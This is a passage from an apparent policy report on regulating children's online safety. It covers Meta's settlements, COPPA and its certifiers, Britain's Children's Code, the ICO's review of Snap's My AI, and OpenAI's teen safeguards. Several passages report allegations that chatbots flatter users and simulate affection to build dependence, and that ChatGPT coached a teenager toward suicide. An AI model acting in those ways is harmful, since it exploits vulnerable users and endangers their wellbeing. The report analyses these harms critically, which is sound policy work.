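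Keller has found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors. The arrangement resembles the strategy of raising rivals' costs, except that Meta has to accept the restrictions too. A reasonable argument for it is that if Instagram closes at midnight and TikTok doesn't, some teenagers will move to TikTok, and Meta will lose users without those teenagers sleeping more. However, the arrangement lets Meta keep the weaker limits until its rivals adopt the stricter ones, so teenagers on Instagram may wait years for protections that Meta has already agreed are workable.

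TikTok responded in September by settling with Alabama for $116.2 million, and it will pay the state another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle too. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments fairly weak compared with Meta's, although some of the language is identical. Bansal and Hendrix explain that Meta's settlement entitles it to equal treatment if a state gives a competitor more favorable terms on comparable claims. A weak agreement with TikTok could therefore loosen Meta's obligations in the state that signs it.

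For five years, an outside auditor will have access to Meta's staff, internal documents and raw data. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The public may never see the evidence, because the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Keller objects more broadly that officials can use private settlements to obtain restrictions that would be unconstitutional if a legislature passed them, and that users, including children, cannot challenge them.

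### Were voluntary commitments "largely ineffective"?

Virginia's JCOTS looked to social media for lessons about chatbots and concluded that platforms' voluntary commitments had been "largely ineffective at addressing harms". It relied on repeated findings by researchers and journalists that safeguards did not work as intended, and on whistleblowers' testimony that companies had disregarded child safety. It also complained that hard data had emerged only gradually, through leaks, journalism and lawsuits.

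The pledges did have some effect. MySpace removed sex offenders, most of Europe's signatories improved their blocking and privacy tools, and eight of the Instagram tools that Béjar's group tested worked as described. But companies were more willing to offer safety tools than to turn them on for everyone. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, cites internal Meta data showing that under 2% of young people adopted some safety tools and that under 1% of young American users were enrolled in parental supervision. By contrast, Meta said in 2025 that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds had stayed in the default Teen Accounts settings, though they needed a parent's permission to loosen them. These figures suggest that a voluntary default can reach far more young people than an optional tool.

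The harm that better pledges would have prevented is harder to estimate. JCOTS itself describes the evidence linking social media to poor mental health as unsettled. It cites a 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies that found a small negative correlation between social media use and mental health, in a field dominated by weak research.

Experts disagreed about the same question in New Mexico. Zachary Ward, testifying for the state, estimated that 21% of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. Three of Meta's experts replied that studies do not definitively establish causation. Biedscheid found Ward's analysis reasonable and thought that Meta's experts had considered too little of the evidence. But Ward used a survey from a single year and could adjust only for the other influences it recorded, so part of his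 figure may reflect teenagers who turned to social media because they were unhappy. A court can also hold a company responsible for contributing to a harm that has several causes, and it is easier to determine whether the company contributed than how much.

The evidence on sexual exploitation depends less on such estimates. In an internal document from June 2019, Meta employees reported that teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", meaning adults who gain children's trust in order to abuse them. Meta therefore had evidence from its own tests that its safeguards were failing.

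Good evidence therefore supports JCOTS's statement that companies often failed to deliver what they promised. The claim that their pledges did little for teenagers' mental health is plausible but unproven, since nobody knows how teenagers would have fared without them. No one has yet shown that the measures in Meta's settlement will do better. So far, the lawsuits have made internal documents public, secured money for treatment, and produced commitments that Meta can't withdraw at will.

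State officials are already using the same approach against chatbot companies. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that their claims closely follow those against Meta. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised harmful products as safe. They also describe sycophancy and simulated emotion as ways of building dependency, much as they had described the features that kept teenagers on Instagram.

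## The US children's privacy law and its industry certifiers

Social networks' pledges had no legal force, but the companies also had to obey the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). Congress passed it in 1998 to protect children from predatory marketing and from strangers who might use their personal details to find them. The FTC writes and enforces the rule that implements it. COPPA is useful for thinking about chatbots because some of its duties depend on what a company knows about a user's age, and it lets private organizations certify companies.

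COPPA applies to commercial websites, apps and other online services aimed at children under 13, and to general services whose operators have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. Under the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the operator must notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting the information. Parents can inspect the data, have it deleted and forbid further collection. The operator must also keep the data secure, and it can't require a child to provide more information than is reasonably necessary for an activity.

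All of these duties concern data. Once a parent has consented, COPPA does not limit how much a service may flatter a child or how difficult it may make it for the child to leave.

### How 13 became the minimum age

Earlier drafts of the law used other ages, and public-interest groups pressed for 13. In *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, boyd, Hargittai and colleagues (2011) note that it is unclear exactly how officials settled on that number. They also explain why the age cutoff spread far beyond children's websites.

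COPPA doesn't require a general social network to ask users their age. If the network asks and an 11-year-old answers truthfully, it has actual knowledge that she is under 13 and must contact her parents, verify their consent and manage her data under special rules. Turning her away is much cheaper, so most general services set a minimum age of 13 in their terms and rejected anyone who gave a younger age. If she tries again with a false birth date, the network lets her in and can collect her data without asking her parents, because it doesn't actually know that she is 11. Checking her age more closely would only bring back the duties it had avoided.

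A company that investigates its users' ages therefore takes on costs that a rival avoids by not checking. This creates an incentive not to check, whether or not a particular company acts on it. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, accuses platforms of "purposefully overlooking" underage users (Fairplay's *Welcoming Senate Passage of COPPA 2.0*). Facebook removed 20,000 underage accounts a day, according to one of its advisers in 2011, but Consumer Reports estimated that year that 7.5 million of the site's 20 million active users under 18 were younger than 13.

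COPPA protects only children in the United States, but most websites applied their age limits worldwide. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company banned children under 13 only because of COPPA. COPPA's age threshold had become a de facto standard for who could use social websites, and chatbot makers apparently adopted it, since OpenAI's minimum age is also 13.

### Parents who helped their children lie

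In July 2011, boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Although Facebook's minimum age was 13, 19% of parents of 10-year-olds said their child had an account, as did 32% of parents of 11-year-olds and 55% of parents of 12-year-olds. Among parents who knew that their child had joined before turning 13, 68% had helped create the account.

Of the parents who had helped an underage child join Facebook, 90% said that it had a minimum age, although many parents in the survey got the number wrong or thought it was only a recommendation. In the whole sample, 78% could think of a situation in which they would let their child sign up for a service before its minimum age, most often for schoolwork. Still, 89% thought Facebook should have a minimum age, and on average they suggested 14.9 years, almost two years above the actual limit.

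When the researchers asked why Facebook had a minimum age, only two parents mentioned privacy. Others thought it existed because of adult content or sexual predators. Congress had meant to let parents decide about their children's data, but at the sign-up page parents had to choose between keeping their child off Facebook and helping the child lie about their age.

The survey relied on an online panel and on what parents knew, so it would have missed accounts that children kept secret. The age limit probably still kept some children out. The same paper cites European research in which children under 13 were generally more likely to use social networks in countries where the leading network had no age limit. But the children who got in despite the limit lost the protections that COPPA was supposed to give them.

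A false birth date also stays on file, so a 10-year-old who claims to be 13 will appear to be 18 at age 15 and will miss any safeguards the company later introduces for teenagers.

The FTC considered the problem of false ages in its 2005 and 2010 reviews but recommended no particular action. Before the 2025 rule, some commenters asked it to require more than a self-declared age from services that attract children but aren't mainly for them. The FTC declined because it lacked adequate evidence on the benefits and burdens. It left companies free to use better methods, but it did not grant one commenter's request to let services collect photographs for age estimation without parental consent. The actual-knowledge test is in the statute, so only Congress can replace it.

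### How the safe harbor works

COPPA's safe harbor resembles co-regulation. An industry group or other organization writes its own guidelines and submits them to the FTC. The FTC can approve them only if they protect children at least as well as the federal rule, include independent assessments of member companies, and give members effective incentives to comply. The approved organization charges companies for certification and reviews each one at least once a year. The FTC treats certified companies as complying with COPPA.

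A good practical argument for this arrangement is that the rule covers far more operators than the FTC could inspect every year. FTC staff estimate the number at about 6,140. Private certifiers can add inspectors at the industry's expense, and a small company can get advice before it breaks the law. These benefits depend on the certifiers finding violations and acting on them.

### What happened when researchers ran the apps

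In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children. They ran the apps on phones with software modified to record what information each app accessed and where the app sent it. An automated tool tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes. Random tapping can't supply a parent's verified consent, so any personal information that left the phone was sent without that consent. With eight phones, the team could test about 1,000 apps a day.

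About 57% of the apps potentially violated COPPA, mostly because of advertising and analytics code from other companies. Reyes and colleagues suspect that many developers misunderstood this code and broke the rules unintentionally, though developers also earn more from advertising if they collect more data.

The researchers searched the web for seals and privacy policies to find out which apps had a certificate. They identified 237, from seven certifiers.

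| What the app did | Certified apps (237) | All apps tested (5,855) |
|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact data without consent | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| – GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| – Email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| – Identity of the Wi-Fi hotspot, which can reveal location | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Sent data to companies whose own terms ban use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |
| Sent personal data or identifiers unencrypted | 32.5% | 40.0% |

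Certified apps sent location or contact data at twice the overall rate of 4.8%, and the gap was widest for Wi-Fi data. Much of the overall gap comes from one certifier, TRUSTe. Ten of its 24 certified apps sent location or contact data, compared with two of the 109 apps certified by the Children's Advertising Review Unit or the ESRB (the video game ratings board). Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate for certified apps falls to 6.6%, close enough to the overall rate that chance could explain the difference. TRUSTe's 24 apps also came from only seven companies, so a few developers' habits could have had a large effect.

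The study is weak evidence that certification made apps worse, because the researchers did not compare apps before and after certification, and companies that rely heavily on advertising might be more likely to seek a certificate. It is much better evidence that certification did not noticeably improve apps on average. Some of the data transfers may have been legal under exemptions that an automated test can't detect, but random tapping misses much of what an app can do, so the true number of violations could also be higher. Reyes and colleagues conclude that industry self-regulation "appears to be ineffective", which the study supports better for certifiers on average than for each one individually.

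COPPA's certifiers had a much clearer rule to enforce than the chemical industry's auditors did, at least for location data, yet some still approved apps that seemed to break it. Running an app for ten minutes would reveal many of these data transfers, which an inspector who read only the company's privacy policy would miss.

### Aristotle leaves the program

The FTC approved Aristotle International as a certifier in 2012. The company was mainly known for supplying email lists and data services to political campaigns, according to MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program*. Early in 2021, the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members enough. Aristotle's reply was inadequate, and FTC staff told the company they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, before the commissioners could vote.

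In August 2021, the FTC announced the removal of Aristotle, the first certifier removed since the rule took effect two decades earlier. Samuel Levine, then acting director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said there was "a clear conflict of interest" when companies fund the organizations that are supposed to police them. A strict certifier risks losing clients to a lenient one, and clients have little reason to complain about lax inspections.

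One removal in 20 years could mean the other certifiers were doing well or that the FTC rarely looked closely. The app tests make the second more plausible, although the announcement did not identify any Aristotle member that had violated COPPA. PRIVO, a competing certifier, applauded the removal and said not all safe harbors were equal to the task. It also met with congressional staff to make sure that any new law would keep the safe harbor, on which its certification business depends. In the 2018 tests, seven of the 57 apps that PRIVO had certified sent location or contact data without consent.

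### What certifiers must do now

The 2025 rule gives the FTC and the public more information about the six remaining certifiers. Each must publish a list of the websites and services it has certified and update the list every six months. The lists make it easier for researchers to repeat the 2018 comparison because they no longer have to search for seals. Certifiers must also review their members' data security, not only their privacy practices.

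In their annual reports to the FTC, certifiers must name every member and any that have left, describe their own business model, and explain how they decide whether to discipline a company. They must also include each disciplinary action and copies of any relevant consumer complaints they have received. They need not report a problem if the company fixed it promptly and was not disciplined. Every three years, certifiers must also describe the technology they use to assess members, though the FTC set no minimum standard for it.

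The FTC decided not to make certifiers publish their assessments of individual companies. It reasoned that the assessments may contain confidential information, and that certifiers might identify fewer problems if the results were public. These concerns are reasonable, but as a result parents can find out only whether a product is certified, not how well it did in its assessment.

The agency also decided it didn't need a new rule on conflicts of interest. One commenter pointed out that certifiers naturally want more members, and another objected to certifiers selling compliance advice to companies they inspect. The ESRB denied that the system had an inherent conflict and pointed to the FTC's "robust" oversight. Five years after Levine's warning, companies still choose and pay their own certifiers. The new reports may help the FTC notice a lenient certifier if its staff read them critically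 and check some products themselves.

### Congress tries to replace the knowledge test

Companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of the new rule, but the age threshold is still 13, according to Rijo's *Explaining COPPA*, published in September 2026. IAPP's *Markey outlines where US Senate stands with children's online safety* reports that the Senate voted 91–3 in 2024 for a package that would have updated COPPA, but it stalled in the House.

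The Senate passed a new version without opposition in March 2026. It would extend COPPA's restrictions to teenagers aged 13 to 16 unless they consent to the collection of their data (The Washington Times, 2026). It would also cover companies whose knowledge of a user's age is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) contrasts this with a House proposal that would keep the actual-knowledge test for smaller companies, but would also hold larger platforms responsible if they willfully disregarded information that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that a user was a child or teenager.

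In June, the House passed a wider child-safety package by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package left out a duty of care that senators considered essential. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, including measures on AI chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

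### What this means for chatbot rules

Congress tied COPPA's duties to whether a company knows that a user is a child. Companies found that asking for a birth date was enough to avoid most of these duties. This practice became normal and lasted without any leading company having to defend it. A chatbot law that protects only users whom the operator knows to be minors, as California's 2025 law does in part, could create the same incentive to avoid learning users' ages.

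Chatbot companies arguably have less excuse than Facebook had in 2011 for not knowing that a user is a child, because children may mention their school year, their teachers or an upcoming birthday in conversation. Under an actual-knowledge test, a company could argue that its software had processed these remarks but that nobody at the company knew the child's age. A test based on what the evidence implies would make that argument harder, and a duty to estimate every user's age would largely rule it out. Either rule would encourage companies to analyze private conversations more closely and would sometimes lead them to treat adults as children. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by requiring some protections, such as a crisis protocol, for users of every age.

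If chatbot companies choose and pay their certifiers, as companies in COPPA's certification programs do, the certifiers will have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign the certifiers and pay them from a common fee. It could also retest a random sample of certified chatbots and withdraw approval from certifiers that repeatedly miss serious failures. Independent audits of chatbots will be harder than the app tests. A phone can automatically record that an app sent a child's location, but a person has to judge whether a long conversation made a child more dependent.

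## Britain's Children's Code and its American copies

Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, requires online services to build their defaults and features around children's interests. It avoids COPPA's knowledge test by covering services that under-18s are likely to use, even those built for adults.

Parliament required the code in the Data Protection Act 2018, after a debate led by Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords and founder of the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, wrote the code and gave companies a year to prepare before it took full effect in September 2021.

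The ICO's *Age appropriate design code* explains how existing data protection law applies to children, and its foreword stresses that the code is not a new law. The ICO can't fine a company just for ignoring the code, but it considers the code when deciding whether a company has broken the underlying law, which carries fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Parliament later wrote part of the code into law. *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* explains that since February 5, 2026, services that children are likely to use must take account of "children's higher protection matters" in their design.

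### What the 15 standards require

The standards in the ICO's *Age appropriate design* cover children's best interests, risk assessment, users' ages, transparency, detrimental uses of data, companies' own policies, default settings, data minimization, data sharing, location, parental controls, profiling, nudging, connected toys, and tools for exercising data rights. Several are directly relevant to chatbots.

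Under the first standard, a company must treat children's best interests as a primary consideration when it designs a service. It may still pursue profit, but it has to consider how its choices will affect children. It must also complete a data protection impact assessment before any high-risk use of personal data. The assessment describes what the company will do with the data, why that is necessary, what could go wrong for users and how the company will reduce the risk.

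The code's standard on age removes much of the incentive COPPA gives companies to avoid learning how old their users are. A company can either establish users' ages with a level of certainty appropriate to the risk or apply the code's protections to everyone.

Settings must give children high privacy by default, and profiling must be off unless the company has a compelling reason to turn it on. A chatbot that uses a teenager's past conversations to shape later replies arguably profiles that teenager, so its operator would have to justify turning this memory on by default.

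The ban on nudging covers only design that pushes children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy settings. A chatbot that makes a child feel guilty for saying goodbye would not necessarily break it. The ICO might instead rely on the standard against using children's data in ways that harm their wellbeing, but because the code covers psychological harm only when it involves data use, the ICO would have to show that the chatbot used personal data to keep the child talking.

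### Did the code change products?

The main evidence comes from Wood (2024), *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, a study for the Digital Futures for Children centre. Wood searched company websites and news articles for changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced between 2017 and early 2024 to protect children's privacy or safety. He recorded each change separately, even when one press release contained several, and sorted them by type. He also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed and why, but only eight answered, and none answered fully.

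Wood found 128 changes at the four companies. Meta announced 61 of them, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. The most changes in a single year, 42, came in 2021, when the code took full effect.

| Type of change | Example | Number, 2017–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Private accounts for teenagers | 63 |
| Optional tool | Parental controls | 37 |
| Information | Privacy notices written for children | 21 |
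| Support | Ways to report harmful content | 7 |

Only five of the companies' announcements mentioned a law, and none named the code. Four cited the EU's Digital Services Act and one an EU directive on audiovisual media. Wood therefore inferred the code's influence from the timing and nature of the changes. Defaults, which the code specifically requires, made up 25 of the 42 changes in 2021 (60%), compared with 38 of the 86 in all other years (44%). The 2021 defaults included Instagram's private default for new users under 16.

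This is reasonable evidence that the code caused some of the changes, but not of how many. The study had no comparison group of companies outside the code's reach, and American officials were also pressing Meta about children in 2021. The count also gives equal weight to minor and major changes, and omits any that companies never announced. Wood had been a senior official at the ICO when it wrote the code, and the centre is a joint venture between the London School of Economics and Kidron's 5Rights Foundation, so neither was disinterested. Even so, the changes contrast sharply with the results of earlier voluntary pledges, whose European signatories had mostly failed to adopt private defaults when no law required them.

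Instagram also introduced its private default outside Britain, much as websites had applied COPPA's age limit worldwide. A large company may find it easier to run one version of its product. Wood asked companies to state where each change applied, since their announcements often left this unclear.

The 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* describes a follow-up that recorded 108 changes from 2024 to 2026 across 70 platforms, including chatbots. Some major platforms had shifted from protective defaults to tools that children or parents must turn on, which is a step backward because few families use such tools.

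Neither study measured whether children were safer. The Internet Policy Review's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* raises the possibility that platforms are learning to satisfy regulators while the risks persist. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair cited recent research by Ofcom, the communications regulator, that gives this worry some support. Nine months after platforms came under new duties to protect children from harmful content, Ofcom had found no significant change in how much of it children saw. Those duties come from a separate law, the Online Safety Act 2023, and nine months is a short time. But the finding is a reason not to treat the number of product changes as a measure of protection.

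### The investigation of Snapchat's My AI

The ICO's first major test of a chatbot used by teenagers began in 2023. Snap started considering a generative AI feature that January and launched My AI, which ran on OpenAI's technology, for paying Snapchat subscribers on February 27. It extended the chatbot to all British users on April 19, one day before a meeting with the ICO where My AI was on the agenda. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in the weeks before the wider launch were aged 13 to 17.

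When the ICO asked informally for Snap's risk assessment, the company said it "was not minded to share it at this stage". The regulator then used its legal powers to obtain four versions, the first dated three days before the launch. In October 2023, it provisionally concluded that Snap had broken data protection law in two ways.

The first allegation was that the assessments were inadequate because Snap had not properly considered the risks of advertising to teenagers, of collecting sensitive information on a large scale, or of teenagers failing to understand what a new technology did with their data. In early versions of the assessments, Snap stated that My AI's risks were "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17 but listed no extra measures to protect them.

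The second allegation was that Snap should have consulted the ICO before launch. A company must do this if its own assessment finds a high risk that its safeguards don't sufficiently reduce, and all four versions of Snap's assessment recorded such a risk for teenagers. The ICO threatened to make Snap stop using British users' data for My AI until it produced an acceptable assessment.

Snap submitted a fifth, far more detailed version in November, which considered each of the code's 15 standards and identified seven main risks. One was that teenagers might overshare with My AI or depend on it too much for emotional support, which could leave them isolated or lonely. Data protection law therefore led Snap to document the risk of emotional dependence, even though no British law mentioned it.

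Snap also described or introduced several safeguards:

- It took the lower of a user's stated age and the age it inferred, and told OpenAI's model whether the user was a minor so that the model could adjust its answers.
- It rewrote the notice that users see when they first open My AI, and advised teenagers to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer.
- It let parents see whether their child was talking to My AI, and later let them turn it off.
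- It made My AI refuse to write school essays.

The ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or an order, satisfied that the fifth assessment met the legal requirements. On the failure to consult, it accepted a Snap executive's sworn explanation that staff had meant to record the remaining risk to teenagers as "medium" and had copied the wrong rating from one version to the next. It noted, however, that Snap had repeated an important mistake four times in a process the company called rigorous.

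The ICO's decision covered only Snap's compliance as of November 22, 2023, almost nine months after launch, and made no finding about the rest of My AI's data use. The ICO also did not endorse Snap's reasoning, including the doubtful prediction that users would be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine. It checked whether Snap had considered the risks, but did not test how My AI answered a lonely or suicidal teenager. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) told other companies to address these risks before launch. The case gave them some reason to do so, although Snap had kept My AI running throughout.

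### Which chatbots British law covers in 2026

By November 2026, eight in ten British children were using AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The Children's Code applies to most of the chatbots children are likely to use, but it regulates only how operators handle children's data. The main law on what chatbots say is the Online Safety Act, which Parliament wrote largely with social networks and search engines in mind.

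Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with each other, searches several websites or databases, or can generate pornography. These criteria have little to do with how dangerous a chatbot is. A companion chatbot that talks privately with one teenager may fall outside the Act, while a general assistant is covered because it can search the web. Early in 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualized images created by its chatbot, Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way.

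The government says the Act already covers most of the chatbots popular with children. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, gave the government the power to close the gap, and on December 8 it began a consultation on how to use that power. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) proposes that operators assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including content that encourages suicide. Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

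A critic quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) objected that the power addresses only illegal harms and leaves out coercive control by chatbots. The objection is sound with regard to psychological safety, because flattering a user or encouraging emotional dependence is not illegal. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) sets out separate plans that go further for children.

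| Rule | Chatbots covered | What it controls | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Code | Those that under-18s are likely to use | Use of children's data | In full effect since 2021 |
| Online Safety Act | Those that search, let users share content or can generate pornography | Illegal content, content harmful to children, and children's access to pornography | In force |
| Extension of the Act | Standalone chatbots and other AI services | Illegal content | Consultation open until January 26, 2027 |
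| New rules for under-18s | To be defined, with business and customer service chatbots exempt | Compulsory breaks and limits on sexual content | Regulations promised by July 2027 |

Compulsory breaks would be Britain's first rule aimed directly at emotional dependence on chatbots. The government has not yet decided how long or frequent the breaks should be. It has also promised action against chatbots that give children harmful mental health advice, and might ban children from some services if other measures fail.

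### California's version in court

California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. Like the British code, it covers services that under-18s are likely to use and calls for risk assessments, protective defaults and limits on the use of children's data. It also bans certain dark patterns, design choices that impair users' ability to decide for themselves. NetChoice, a trade association, sued to stop the law with funding from members such as Google and Meta, which were adapting their products to Britain's code.

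NetChoice relies mainly on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. If a law regulates speech because of its content, the state usually has to prove that the restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary, a test that few laws pass.

The first part of California's code to fail was the requirement that companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to give opinions on what might harm children and pressed them to remove lawful material. NetChoice described the companies' role as that of "roving censors". The ICO's case against Snap, Britain's first chatbot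 case, had depended entirely on a risk assessment, and California has lost that part of the code, at least for now.

A lower court blocked the whole Act again in March 2025, and the state appealed. On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted part of that order in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to block a provision in general before anyone has seen how the state applies it. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that NetChoice had not met the demanding standard for such a challenge to the Act's definition of the services it covers or to its age-estimation rule. But the judges agreed that the challenged limits on data use and the ban on dark patterns were probably too vague, because a company could not reliably tell what was "materially detrimental" to a child or in children's "best interests".

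Both sides claimed success. NetChoice said five of the six substantive provisions it had challenged were still blocked. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, emphasized the parts that could now take effect. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, said these parts included age estimation and most of the protective default settings, but warned that enforcement might still be some way off if NetChoice renewed its challenge in the lower court.

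### Is design speech?

Supporters of design codes reply that design is not speech. If a law requires an app to turn off location sharing for children, everyone can still say and read what they did before. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which often opposes online safety laws on free speech grounds, accepts part of this argument. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* welcomed the 2024 ruling but noted that privacy rules that don't depend on content are often constitutional.

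Opponents answer that some design choices determine what people can see. A recommendation feed selects speech, and age checks can deter adults from reading lawful material or require them to give up their anonymity. Courts have not struck down every such rule on these grounds. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, points out that the same court upheld a California law on addictive social media feeds in September 2025. Johnson had filed a brief for Common Sense Media supporting the design code, so her optimism is unsurprising, but the two rulings suggest that lawmakers can regulate some features if they describe them precisely.

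The claim that design is not speech is therefore too broad. It is strongest where an official could check compliance without reading content, as with location sharing or overnight notifications. It is weaker for chatbots, because flattery and simulated affection are design choices that the chatbot expresses in words.

### The redrafted state codes

Other states have tried to avoid California's problems. Maryland's 2024 law requires assessments that focus on data practices and product features, but it still relies on children's best interests, which may expose it to the objection that succeeded in California. NetChoice has challenged that law too. Vermont and Nebraska passed their codes in 2025, and South Carolina had passed one by March 2026. According to EPIC, these three laws don't use the terms that the Ninth Circuit found vague, so NetChoice can't easily use that ruling to challenge them.

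Vermont's code, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to avoid designs that foreseeably cause emotional distress or compulsive use in minors. Under the code, the content a minor views is not enough by itself to establish these harms. Nebraska's code relies more on specific tools and default settings.

Precise rules are easier to defend in court and easier for companies to follow, but they can quickly become outdated. A list of features written for social networks may cover autoplay but miss a chatbot that agrees with everything a teenager says. Britain's best-interests standard can cover a new harm without an amendment, as Snap's assessment of emotional dependence showed. American lawmakers have less freedom to use such open-ended language, so they will probably have to revise their codes more often.

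### What the voluntary IEEE 2089 standard adds

Companies can also adopt design standards voluntarily. In 2021, the engineering body IEEE published standard 2089, a framework for age-appropriate digital services based on principles from the 5Rights Foundation. It turns broad aims into steps for development teams, such as recognizing that some users are children, considering their needs at each stage of design, presenting terms they can understand and keeping records of decisions. Companies can use it in countries without a children's code, and it raises no First Amendment problem because no government requires it.

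IEEE 2089 is voluntary and mainly prescribes a process. The chemical industry's certification also prescribed a process, and it made no discernible difference to emissions. A chatbot company could document every step of IEEE 2089 and still release a model that fosters dependence, unless someone also tested how the model behaves with children.

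## OpenAI's rules for teenagers and its rivals' different choices

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, he started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork. His parents allege that it later coached him toward suicide. OpenAI has denied their allegations, according to *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT*.

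Over the following year, OpenAI introduced five sets of measures for teenagers. They affect more young people than any other chatbot company's rules do. When the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, surveyed children aged 9 to 17, 40% mentioned ChatGPT, far more than mentioned any other chatbot.

### Five steps in a year

OpenAI began with parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours, change some settings and receive alerts about dangerous conversations. The controls don't cover teenagers whose parents never link an account, and few families adopted the equivalent tools on Instagram.

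In November, OpenAI published its Teen Safety Blueprint. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) reports that the company hoped legislators would use it to draft safety standards, at a time when some senators wanted to ban chatbots for minors. MLex's *OpenAI sets out global ‘teen safety blueprint’ for AI providers, policy makers* (2025) reports that OpenAI also called on all AI companies to predict users' ages and give the under-18 version to anyone whose age was in doubt. OpenAI later published versions of the blueprint for Japan and Europe.

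The blueprint mostly described measures that OpenAI already offered or was about to introduce. A law modeled on it would therefore have required little new from OpenAI, which is one of the signs of entrenchment, but more from any rival that relied on self-declared ages.

In December, OpenAI added rules for under-18s to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Curry (2025), in *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, reported that the rules accompanied the release of GPT-5.2. They commit OpenAI to putting teenagers' safety first, encouraging them to seek support offline, treating them neither as children nor as adults, and being open about how the model should behave. The American Psychological Association gave feedback on a draft of the rules but cannot enforce them. Models can also fail to follow the Model Spec, which is only a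 target for training.

OpenAI then introduced age prediction in January 2026 and ChatGPT for Teens on August 18. The teenage version is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI turns on for particular accounts, not a separate app or model. Teenagers can't turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content. They also get reminders to take breaks, and parents with linked accounts can now receive alerts about eating disorders as well as suicide and self-harm.

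OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rules out romantic language with users under 18 and says that ChatGPT should neither foster dependence nor give the impression that it has feelings. The chemical industry's record suggested that voluntary rules would do more to prevent suicide than to prevent dependence. OpenAI has at least written a rule against fostering dependence, although outside testers found that ChatGPT did not always follow it.

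### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

A user can enter the teenage version of ChatGPT by giving an age between 13 and 17. OpenAI's software also estimates whether users who claim to be adults are under 18, based on their stated age, how long the account has existed, when they are active, how they use ChatGPT and what they talk about. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT switches to the teenage version automatically. An adult placed there by mistake can leave by proving their age to an outside identity-checking company.

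Any system that estimates age can mistake adults for minors or minors for adults, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that OpenAI's software recognizes 90% of them but also mistakes 10% of adults for minors. It would restrict 90 minors and 90 adults, so half the people in the teenage version would be adults. If OpenAI required stronger evidence before restricting anyone, the software might misjudge only 2% of adults but recognize only 60% of minors. It would then restrict 18 adults but leave 40 minors in the adult version.

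When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it provides the under-18 version. This seems right for safety, because a teenager mistaken for an adult loses every protection designed for teenagers, including alerts to parents. Adults wrongly given the under-18 version lose access to some content and may have to show identity documents, which reduces their privacy.

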